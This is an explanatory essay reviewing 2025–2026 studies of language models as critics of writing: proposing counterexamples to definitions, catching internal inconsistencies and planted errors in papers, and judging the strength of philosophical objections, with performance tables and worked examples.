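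An author who stipulates a meaning makes no claim about how other people use the word, so a mismatch with ordinary usage is not an objection. If the teacher writes "in this essay, a late start means nine o'clock or later", a critic can't refute this by pointing to a school that opens at ten to nine and calls that late. The critic could still object that the definition doesn't suit the essay's argument. A mismatch is an objection to a philosopher's account of what "know" ordinarily means, because that account does make a claim about usage. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition between these two kinds, which keeps a term's central uses and stipulates the rest.

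A model can only apply a stipulated definition that it has seen. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on documents, such as contracts, that give familiar words special meanings. On a set of synthetic questions, adding the document's own definition raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97%. An author who gives a model chapter four without the definitions from chapter one should therefore expect some irrelevant counterexamples.

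### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes pass the time by attacking and repairing one another's definitions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same with ten nouns, such as "friend", and ten verbs, such as "to lie". Each chain of revisions began with a simple definition by Drucker, a philosopher, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One model instance described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated.

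In one set of chains, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged the results. All four models now have successors.

To check those judgments, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human and Opus, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

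Three of the cases show where a proposed counterexample can fail. The starting definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model described a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. All five humans and Opus accepted this counterexample as valid. The definition was too narrow because poker is still a game when a player isn't having fun.

A model gave a counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity, describing a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The humans and Opus rejected the counterexample. It relied on a misreading of the definition, which already covered the family because two miles can be close in sparsely populated country.

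The third case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which a model offered as an example that a revised definition of "game" wrongly excluded. Four of the five humans said that this is not a game, and the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to unnamed psychologists and game theorists. The dispute is about what "game" means, and some philosophers, notably Wittgenstein, have argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the word. I would treat such make-believe as a borderline case, which an author can include or exclude to suit the purpose of the definition.

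### Why the definitions grew

The early counterexamples were much better than the later ones. Opus rated its counterexamples valid 69% of the time in the first round, 42–50% in the next two and 17–30% from the sixth round to the tenth. Since Opus was more lenient than the humans, the true rates are probably lower.

In the 50-round chains, the rated accuracy of the definitions rose only modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off, so better definitions with fewer faults to find may explain only part of the falling rate. Meanwhile, the definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, and their rating for conciseness fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7.

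This may happen because each round of the loop calls for a counterexample and then a repair, whether or not anything is wrong. For example, a model might repair the definition of "neighbour" to include the rural family, so that a neighbour is someone who lives in close proximity or, in sparsely populated areas, whoever lives nearest. The new clause is unnecessary because the definition already covered the family. It also makes a household 60 miles from an isolated lighthouse the keeper's neighbour. The next critic can raise this as a valid counterexample, and the definition gets another clause to fix a fault that the last repair created.

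The chains show problems similar to those in this invented example. The longer definitions became lists of special cases. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference.

Invalid counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, though. Drucker and Mahowald found that models often responded to valid ones with a list of exceptions too, despite instructions not to. They also suggest that models may mistake length for quality. Separating these causes would require rerunning the loop with only the counterexamples that humans accept passed to the repair stage. An author can apply the same filter by checking each counterexample before revising, and can stop after two or three rounds.

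### How far to trust the result

The human raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans, and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. In one proposed counterexample to a definition of "accuse", a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous. Because the raters disagreed so much, the 32% figure is rough. But random disagreement would go in both directions, so it can't explain why Opus was the lenient one in 96 of 108 cases.

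A bigger problem for the 50-round chains is the age of the models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked whether an example fitted a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with this weakness will struggle to tell a counterexample from a case the definition handles. Current models may do better in long chains.

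The study also had no human comparison. Philosophers have improved some definitions over decades of argument, but nobody knows how well they would do in 50 quick rounds.

Somewhat newer models still found fault with sound definitions in a study of software terms. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty copy of each by deleting a phrase or swapping words. They asked models whether each definition was correct.

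| Model | Correct definitions rejected | Faulty definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 83.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 66.8% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.4% | 63.0% |

If each rejection counts as a criticism, GPT-5.2 without reasoning had a recall of 96% but a precision of only 53%, hardly better than rejecting everything. Opus 4.6 had a precision of 71% and missed over a third of the faulty definitions. In a sample of wrongly rejected definitions, most models usually based their explanations on misreadings or invented faults. GPT-5.2 with reasoning more often gave a coherent criticism that applied too strict a standard.

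The rejection rates may be inflated, because even a perfect definition is hard to approve without the term it defines. The printed prompt has a slot for the definition but no separate one for the term, so it is unclear whether the models always received the term.

The study also found that a model can miss a real fault by supplying a missing condition from its own knowledge. "Demand paging" is a technique for moving data from auxiliary to main storage only when a program needs it. When Ejaz and colleagues deleted the words "to main storage", Opus 4.6 accepted the result while describing the data as going into main memory. An expert author can easily do the same when rereading a draft, so a second reader would be especially useful for catching this kind of fault.

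### Counterexamples in mathematics

Models have a much better record with counterexamples in mathematics, where a single counterexample refutes a general conjecture just as it refutes a definition. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observes that almost all of the most famous problems that models had solved by August 2026 were solved with counterexamples. He suggests that models benefit from knowing a lot of mathematics and being able to try many ideas quickly.

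AI systems can also check the counterexamples they propose. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes the search as guess and check, in which the model proposes an object and then verifies that it breaks the rule. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, was hard to find but quick to check, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026). A counterexample to a definition of "game" can't be checked the same way, because no calculation can settle whether make-believe is a game.

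Even in mathematics, a counterexample can refute the wording of a claim but not what its author meant. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried them first, and stronger models, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro, tried those that remained. Together they proposed counterexamples to 70. One was the trivial group, which has only one element, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". A reviewing model judged that many of the counterexamples from the first two attempts exploited imprecise wording or a missing assumption, even though the models had been told to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

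Such a criticism can be correct but is often minor, because the author can fix the false statement by adding the word "non-trivial". It still helps to know about the error before publication. The counterexamples that GPT-6 Astra Pro found on the last attempt were more substantial. The reviewing model classed five of the six as non-trivial modifications of known constructions.

### Letting a program find the cases

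Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, searched for difficult legal cases without relying on a model to think of them. They had nine models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions, joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A logic program then found the combinations of facts for which two trees led to different verdicts, and Opus turned a selection of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

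In one story, a gym manager made up a contract clause on the spot and could not prove that the customer had negotiated it. EU law protects consumers from unfair terms that were not individually negotiated. Kimi K2.5's definition protected the customer only if the gym had both drafted the clause in advance and lacked proof of negotiation. The correct reading does not require both, so the story was a valid counterexample and showed that the definition was too narrow.

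Another story was about police software that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act banned it and four allowed it. The split came from an exception for law enforcement whose wording legal commentators also dispute. Repairing the models' definitions could not settle the disagreement, because the law itself is ambiguous.

The method finds a fault only if two versions disagree about it. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both defined "not individually negotiated" as drafted in advance, although the law gives that as only one way a term can meet the description. Comparing their versions could not reveal this shared mistake.

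## Comparing distant parts of a text

In the teacher's essay, the introduction gives the rise in exam marks as 12% and the results table gives it as 8%. A critic doesn't need to know anything about schools to notice the conflict, but it has to connect two passages that may be many pages apart. Language models can be good at this, though they still miss many conflicts and sometimes flag something as missing when the draft contains it.

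### What counts as an internal inconsistency

A draft is internally inconsistent if two of its passages cannot both be true. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives a strict version of this definition for spotting contradictions in AI models' answers. The two passages must be about the same thing, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure, and the writer must not have withdrawn either one. By this standard, 12% and 8% conflict only if both describe the same pupils and the same exams. If 12% is for final-year pupils and 8% is for the whole school, both can be true, and the teacher only needs to label them.

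A conflict is less obvious when a term changes meaning. Suppose the essay's evidence comes from schools that start at nine, but its conclusion recommends a "late start", meaning any time after half past eight. Each sentence may be true as it uses the term, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

Comparing passages can also reveal a claim that goes further than its evidence. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes an empirical paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main finding. If the results show only that two things occur together, a claim in the abstract that one causes the other doesn't follow from them, even though both the results and the claim could be true. Judging the methods takes knowledge of the field, but a reader can check the later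 links mostly from the paper itself.

Detecting a factual error requires outside knowledge. The paper that described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million could have repeated the wrong figure on every page without contradicting itself. An inconsistency proves that at least one passage is wrong, but it usually doesn't show which. The teacher has to check the marks to find out whether 12% or 8% is right.

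### Why models find these faults and why they miss them

A person who reaches the results table half an hour after reading the introduction has to remember the 12%. A language model keeps the text in its context window, and its attention mechanism lets it draw on any earlier part while it processes a later one, so the introduction is still available word for word when the model reaches the table.

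A model may never compare two conflicting passages that are far apart in a draft. A draft of 300 sentences contains 44,850 pairs of sentences, and nothing ensures that a model checks each pair for a conflict. Length seems to make this worse. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that models used in building a review system understood a paper less well as the input grew, even when all of it fitted in the context window.

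Some review tools don't give the model the whole text. One system that Teo and colleagues tested cuts a paper off after 6,500 tokens. Others summarise as they go, as the models in the study by Kim and colleagues did when their context windows filled up. If a summary turns "marks rose by 12%" into "marks rose", the model can't detect that the figure conflicts with the table. If the summary leaves out the number of pupils, the model may wrongly report that the essay never gives one.

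One remedy is to keep notes that point back to the text. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents a critic that reads a paper section by section and logs its claims, each with its source and a status such as "to be verified" or "supported". In the paper's example, an introduction claims that a method is robust across domains. The critic logs the claim, finds that the experiments cover only one domain, and records the gap. But the notes can be wrong. In a human audit, 12.8% of the log entries that the final reviews relied on were not faithful to the paper.

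### Errors planted in 30 preprints

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned numbers, mathematics, citations or "general issues", and ranged from subtle to blatant. Many were internal inconsistencies, such as a decimal that differs between the abstract and the body, percentages that total more than 100, or a methods section that doesn't match the results.

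For each paper, the researchers made three copies with up to four errors each and kept a fourth copy clean. Eleven AI systems reviewed all the copies, and a twelfth reviewed only the astrophysics papers. A majority vote among judge models from three companies determined whether a review had found each error, and a further check with the full paper settled the doubtful cases.

The table gives the percentage of planted errors that seven of the systems found, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. All the models now have successors.

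| Critic | Numbers | General issues | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80.0 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 79.5 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 55.8 / 55.6 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79.1 / 84.4 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13.3 / 4.4 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |
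| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 57.8 / 57.8 | 35.6 / 57.8 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Skepthical | 80.0 / 91.1 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

The researchers' own tool, Skepthical, combines models from three companies with programs that check calculations, and it fetches the papers that a draft cites.

The choice of model made the largest difference. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 978-line prompt that included instructions for checking a paper's numbers and equations helped Gemini and Claude in both astrophysics and machine learning, but it helped GPT-5.5 only in machine learning. An author doesn't need a prompt that long, since GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning with a concise version. The improvement from detailed instructions makes sense if models often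 miss errors because they never make the comparison. An instruction to check the numbers against one another tells the model what to compare instead of leaving it to choose.

The prompt also determined whether a model used its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which lets the model write and run code. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote 21 multi-line scripts and found 91.1% of the numerical errors with the detailed prompt, compared with no scripts and 42.2% of the errors with the short one.

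Errors about the world were harder to find. Some planted errors misreported a cited paper's findings, which a critic often can't detect without reading that paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, several systems found between 50% and 60%, probably because the models' training data included more of that literature.

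Even the strongest systems missed at least a quarter of the subtle errors. The papers were at most 20 pages long, so the results may not hold for a thesis or a book, where conflicting passages can be much further apart.

### False alarms on clean copies

Planted errors measure only recall, so Zubeldia and colleagues also checked each system's objections to the clean copies. A model first removed the tentative objections. Judge models with access to the paper then assessed the general objections, while programs checked those about numbers and mathematics.

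Most systems had a false-alarm rate below 10%, but the rate depended heavily on the subject of the objection. Among the stronger systems, the judges rejected only 3% of general objections. The mathematical check rejected 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical objections made up half of the false alarms in both fields.

The 3% figure is probably too low. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues rejected about 14–18% of AI criticisms, though those came from older models. A judge model may have as little knowledge of a field's customs as the critic does. The contrast between general and mathematical objections may also be exaggerated, because different checkers judged them, and the checker for mathematical objections was part of Skepthical itself. No human expert checked the verdicts on false alarms. Even so, an author should work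 through a mathematical objection by hand before changing an equation.

The false-alarm rate can also rise when the number of false alarms falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections under the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 under the detailed prompt, 9 of them false. The rate rose from 9% to 13% because the detailed prompt removed many general objections, which are rarely wrong.

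### Contradicting a main claim or a minor detail

A useful critic should be especially good at catching contradictions that affect a paper's main claims. Teo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 papers from AI conferences. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each paper as a network in which experimental details support evidence and evidence supports claims. They measured how much a contradiction would matter by counting the links between the contradicted point and the nearest main claim. To plant each contradiction, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite one paragraph in a separate copy of the paper so that it contradicted the chosen point.

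One paper's main claim was that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could use its own image encoder to defend itself against maliciously altered images. The rewritten version said that the encoder was insufficient for this. GPT-4.1 changed the settings of an experiment three links away from the main claim, including raising a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

The researchers' own system was the best critic. It used Claude Sonnet 4, a model now several generations old, and read each paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed notes and finally to write the review. It found more than 70% of the contradictions of main claims, about four times as many as the best existing system. A contradiction counted as found if any of a system's several reviews caught it. A rival system improved considerably when the researchers gave it Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the lead came from the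 choice of model, but the rival still found far fewer contradictions.

All the systems found fewer contradictions further from the main claims. Teo and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure of importance works. Another possible explanation is that some of the distant edits were not contradictions. If a paper mentions its threshold only once, changing it from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the paper consistent, so even a careful reader would not notice the change.

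The same system did much worse on real mistakes. The researchers ran it on 211 papers whose authors had withdrawn them and stated why. It raised a problem similar to the stated one in 26% of the papers and exactly the same problem in 16%. These papers came mostly from mathematics and physics. Finding a flaw in a proof often requires working through the argument, which is harder than comparing two statements. The planted contradictions may also have been unusually easy to spot, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

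### When a planted error barely changes the review

Dycke and Gurevych measured whether a review as a whole changes when a paper's reasoning no longer holds together. They made 391 damaging edits to 133 papers. One edit added "an even greater improvement of 7%" to a reported gain of 5%, though no experiment had shown it. Others presented a correlation as a cause. For comparison, they also made 540 harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. A critic that detects damaged reasoning should write more about the paper's soundness, make fewer positive comments and give a lower score.

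None of the systems reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. The systems used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and other models that are now well out of date.

The systems may still have caught some errors. Their reviews changed a lot even after harmless edits, so one extra criticism could easily go unnoticed. For one system, 27% of the points in the two reviews of a paper matched, and the most consistent system reached 57%. Dycke and Gurevych showed that their measures could detect an artificial critic that paraphrased the original review, added the planted fault and lowered the score. But this was an easier test, because a paraphrase varies much less than a fresh review. When Fang and colleagues later looked directly for the planted faults, they found that their own system had identified 27% of them and its strongest rival 21%.

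Current models also give a paper almost the same score when some of its numbers are wrong. In *PaperAnchor* (November 2026), Nguyen and Bagci changed either one or five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers that had appeared since September, so that the new numbers conflicted with the rest of the paper. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reviewed the original and altered versions and scored them from 0 to 100.

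| Model | Reviews repeating a wrong number (one planted) | Reviews repeating a wrong number (five planted) | Drop in score with five wrong numbers | Typical difference between two reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 57% | 93% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 62% | 92% | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 72% | 98% | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the models detect the errors but hardly take them into account in the score. The claim about the score is well supported. Even when the researchers removed the experiments section and every table, Haiku's score didn't fall, and Opus's fell by only about six points. An author who revises a draft until an AI score stops rising therefore can't assume that the numbers in the draft agree with each other.

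The evidence that the models noticed the errors is weaker. A review counted as repeating a wrong number even if it did so only in its summary, so one that listed "the method reaches 84.8%" among the paper's findings would count even though it had missed the mistake. The share of reviews that pointed out a conflict could therefore be much lower than 90%.

The models did better when they had something to compare the draft with. In a pilot, Nguyen and Bagci showed the models the original and altered papers together, and the models chose the original in 88–94% of pairs. Their explanations showed that they had compared the versions and checked the arithmetic. After a revision, especially one done by an AI system, authors can give a model the old and new versions and ask which numbers changed.

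If the data are available, recalculating a number is safer than asking a model to read it again. The PaperAnchor tool makes an AI writing agent attach a short calculation to every number it adds or changes, and reruns the calculation after each edit. The researchers gave a Sonnet agent drafts with up to six planted errors. It left an average of 3.1 errors per draft without the tool, 3.0 when using the tool was optional, and none when the tool ran automatically. But recalculation doesn't check whether the writer calculated the right thing. In one case, a calculation correctly counted 14 data series, but the sentence was about distinct series, and there were only 12 of those because two were variants of others.

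### Calling something missing when it is there

A critic that overlooks a passage may miss a contradiction, or it may object that the draft lacks what the passage contains. Kim and colleagues describe a clear case of the second error. A paper projected future air pollution in China using results from CMIP6, a set of international climate models. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these models are known to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions and that the paper had not corrected for this.

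The general point was right, and would have been a serious criticism of a paper that ignored the problem. But this paper had a calibration procedure, with its own equation, that adjusted the modelled pollution to match measurements from 2012 to 2017, and the scientist who rated the criticism could give the line numbers for it.

Claude had supported its objection by quoting a sentence from the paper, which said that the projections used formulas and data on future pollutants. The quotation was genuine, but it showed only that this one sentence didn't mention a correction. A critic can show that two passages conflict by finding just those two, but to show that something is missing it has to read the whole text, because a single overlooked paragraph could prove it wrong.

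Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on summarising, but in this case the model may also have raised a standard objection to studies of this kind without checking whether the paper answered it. Giving the model a shorter draft would help with the first problem, but the second requires telling it to search for material before reporting that it is missing.

Authors who check such a complaint should search for related terms as well as the critic's own words. Claude complained about an uncorrected "bias", but a passage that deals with the problem might use only terms like "calibration" or "adjustment".

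Human reviewers make similar mistakes. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (October 2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues used a language model to check concrete criticisms in reviews from NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, against the papers reviewed. The papers clearly refuted 18.2% of these criticisms. King and Worthington found a similar rate for human reviews, about three times their rate for Claude's.

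The figure from Liu and colleagues may be too high because the model checked the criticisms against the final versions of the papers. If a reviewer correctly complained that an experiment was missing and the authors then added it, the final paper would appear to refute the complaint. Both figures also include every criticism that the text contradicts, so neither measures how often people wrongly call something missing. Still, they suggest that human reviewers make this kind of careless mistake at least as often as recent models do.

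These studies also didn't measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have found. It might not be many, since Liu and colleagues estimate that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the distinct issues that further reviewers would eventually raise. But those issues include matters of opinion, which a reviewer may have noticed and decided not to mention.

### Asking for both passages

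An author can check an alleged contradiction quickly if the critic quotes both passages. A teacher told only that "the essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect" would have to reread the whole essay. But if the critic quotes "marks rose by 12%" from the introduction and "all pupils: 8%" from the table, the teacher can find both in a minute and see whether they describe the same pupils and exams. If they do, one of the numbers has to change. If the introduction is about final-year pupils, the criticism is wrong, but it's still worth labelling the 12% as a final-year figure, since other readers may be confused in the same way. And if one of the quotations isn't in the essay, the teacher can discard the criticism.

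The second quotation also distinguishes a contradiction from a mere doubt. Teo and colleagues found that even judge models had difficulty with this distinction. In one unaltered paper, the authors claimed that their improved algorithms required no more resources to run than the originals. An AI critic disputed the claim, and the judge model o4-mini sometimes counted this as finding a contradiction in the paper. The critic may have had good reasons to doubt the claim, but no other passage in the paper contradicted it, so the critic had no second passage to quote.

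Even a well-supported criticism can fail to quote one of the two passages that conflict. When GPT-5.2 noticed the conflict over determinants in the paper on neural-network wavefunctions, it quoted the equation from the main text and part of the source code. It described the conflicting line of the printed algorithm without quoting it, so the paper's authors would have had to look it up.

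## Telling a strong objection from a weak one

If a critic says that two figures in a draft conflict, the author can look them both up. An objection to a philosophical argument is harder to check. Experts still disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, for example, so an author defending it can't test an objection against a known answer.

Cooper and colleagues call questions like this conceptual, meaning that nobody has access to the answer and no accepted method would settle it, but people can still make progress by arguing. They therefore have raters judge the arguments and leave the conclusion open. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, and that philosophy textbooks mostly teach the arguments.

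### Centrality and strength

An objection's centrality is how much of the position depends on the point it attacks, and its strength is how far the attack succeeds. Both range from 0 to 1. You judge centrality by supposing the attacked claim is false and asking how much of the position is left. You judge strength by looking at the critic's reasons.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Bob could object that consequences aren't all that matters. People approve of sacrificing one person to save five in some versions of the trolley problem and condemn it in others, though the same number die. Or he could object that utilitarianism can fail to identify a right action when the amounts of wellbeing are infinite. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, total wellbeing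 has no definite value, so there may be no action that produces the most.

The objection about infinity is easier to make rigorous, because the trolley objection relies on intuitions that Alice may not share. But if Alice has said that she is only discussing finite cases, the objection about infinity is sound but almost irrelevant. The trolley objection still threatens her whole theory, unless she has already explained why she accepts the theory's counterintuitive verdicts. If she has, Bob needs to do more than mention them.

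Multiplying the two scores gives a measure of the damage:

damage to the position = centrality × strength

In the rating instructions that Cooper and colleagues wrote, the product of an objection's centrality and strength is the proportion by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. To use invented numbers, the objection about infinity might have a strength of 0.95 but a centrality of only 0.05, for a product of about 0.05. The trolley objection might have a strength of only 0.4 but a centrality of 0.9, for a product of 0.36, which would reduce that person's confidence from 100% to 64%.

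An objection to a main premise can still have only partial centrality. Suppose an author gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each 50% likely to be true and each enough to establish the conclusion on its own. The conclusion is then 75% likely to be true. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a fall of one-third, so an objection to that reason has a centrality of about 0.33.

The product also matters because raters often can't separate centrality from strength. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails some unimportant criterion. The objection is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting is good, and strong but hardly central if its target is the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The product is low in both cases.

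The same thing happened with a real critique of approval voting, which disputed the claim that voters needn't think strategically. A voter who likes two candidates and hates a third might vote for both, but does better to vote only for the favourite if the third has no chance. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives nearly the same result for both raters, 0.34 and 0.32, even though their separate scores differ.

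### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

The argument about Aunt Dahlia is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts: she believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to. In the critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated, the objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports a belief.

A quick way to find the premise that makes a moral claim is to ask which premises someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept. That person can accept the first, just as an atheist can agree that the Pope believes in God. But they then have to reject the second.

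A better critique in the same dataset, aimed at the second premise, is that the argument works only if people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, and the three experts gave each the full 1.0 for centrality. But the first critique reaches this correct conclusion through bad reasoning, so the experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. They rated the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

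Opus 4 also gave the first critique 1.0 for centrality, so its error was in rating strength. In its reasoning it noted that the first premise describes what someone believes, which defeats the critique. It then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content", called this a well-known fallacy and gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. Many attempts to get from "is" to "ought" do hide a moral claim in a premise, and Opus 4 may have recognised this familiar objection without checking whether this premise was the one that hid the claim.

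This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of mistake, because the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that a few worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures.

### How the experts rated critiques

The first version of the dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The positions came from sources such as books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework. Each critique is a short text that tries to refute a position, and it can contain more than one objection. Raters usually spent five to fifteen minutes on a short position and its critique.

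Besides centrality and strength, they scored five things:

- correctness, which here means the share of the critique's statements that are true
- clarity, or how well a reader can pin down what the critique means
- dead weight, the share of the text that contributes nothing to the argument
- whether the critique sticks to a single issue
- overall quality, which starts from centrality × strength and then takes insight, clarity and errors into account.

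A critique can score 1 for correctness and still be worthless, for example if it makes a true but irrelevant point.

Some of the rules for strength would help any author sort through objections. "The position does not justify its claims" scores zero unless the critic says which claims and what is wrong with them. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this view", also scores zero. So does saying that a policy could have other downsides without naming any. Cooper and colleagues call this point "priced in", because anyone who proposed the policy would already know it.

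Cooper and colleagues remark that the 478 critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, whereas their own long critiques were almost always strong. The raters also noticed that a model would sometimes make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then show in the next few sentences that it hadn't understood it.

This doesn't tell us how weak a typical AI objection is. The researchers had models generate many critiques, then picked ones their best judge models disagreed about and some that those judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier. The raters weren't told who had written each critique, but they could often guess, which may have affected their scores.

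### Agreement between raters, and the reliance on one of them

Emery Cooper, the main rater, and Caspar Oesterheld both rated 209 of the critiques. The researchers measured how far apart two sets of ratings were by taking a weighted average of the gaps between their scores, with half the weight on the overall score. Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 from Cooper's first ratings, while those of GPT-5, then the best model, were 0.208 away. The ratings of two other researchers who each rated over 100 critiques were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

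In a further test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large gaps between ratings shrank to 0.3 or less. In one of these cases, the raters came to agree on a critique's strength even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This supports the idea that people can judge an argument without settling the question it is about.

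Three large disagreements remained. One concerned an argument that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and another's government removes their legs at birth, it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because raters differed on how compelling they found the comparison. Judging an objection that relies on an intuition is not much easier than judging the conclusion it disputes.

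Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques in the original dataset and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the enlarged one. The enlarged dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques have a second rating. Her first ratings are also fairly noisy. When she double-checked most of her ratings in the 52-critique test, before seeing anyone else's, their average distance from the group's final verdict fell from 0.123 to 0.077.

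Double-checking can reduce careless errors but not a bias that the raters share. The other raters were mostly her collaborators, and their agreement with her doesn't show that, say, a committed Kantian would agree too. Cooper and colleagues themselves say that other raters might have differed more over intuitions. I don't think this matters much for cases like Aunt Dahlia's, where the mistake is in the logic, but it does for cases like the missing legs. A model's score on the dataset largely measures how well it agrees with one careful researcher.

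### How well models judge objections

To rank models, Cooper and colleagues took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether a model put the better one first. A wrong order costs the model the gap between the human ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 costs only 0.02, while preferring the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the good one costs nearly 1. A tie costs half the gap. These are some of the average errors from 2025:

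| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The margins of error are around 0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, and all these models now have successors. Newer and larger models generally did better, though Cooper and colleagues had considered it possible that training a model to please users, or to be cautious, would make it a worse judge of philosophy.

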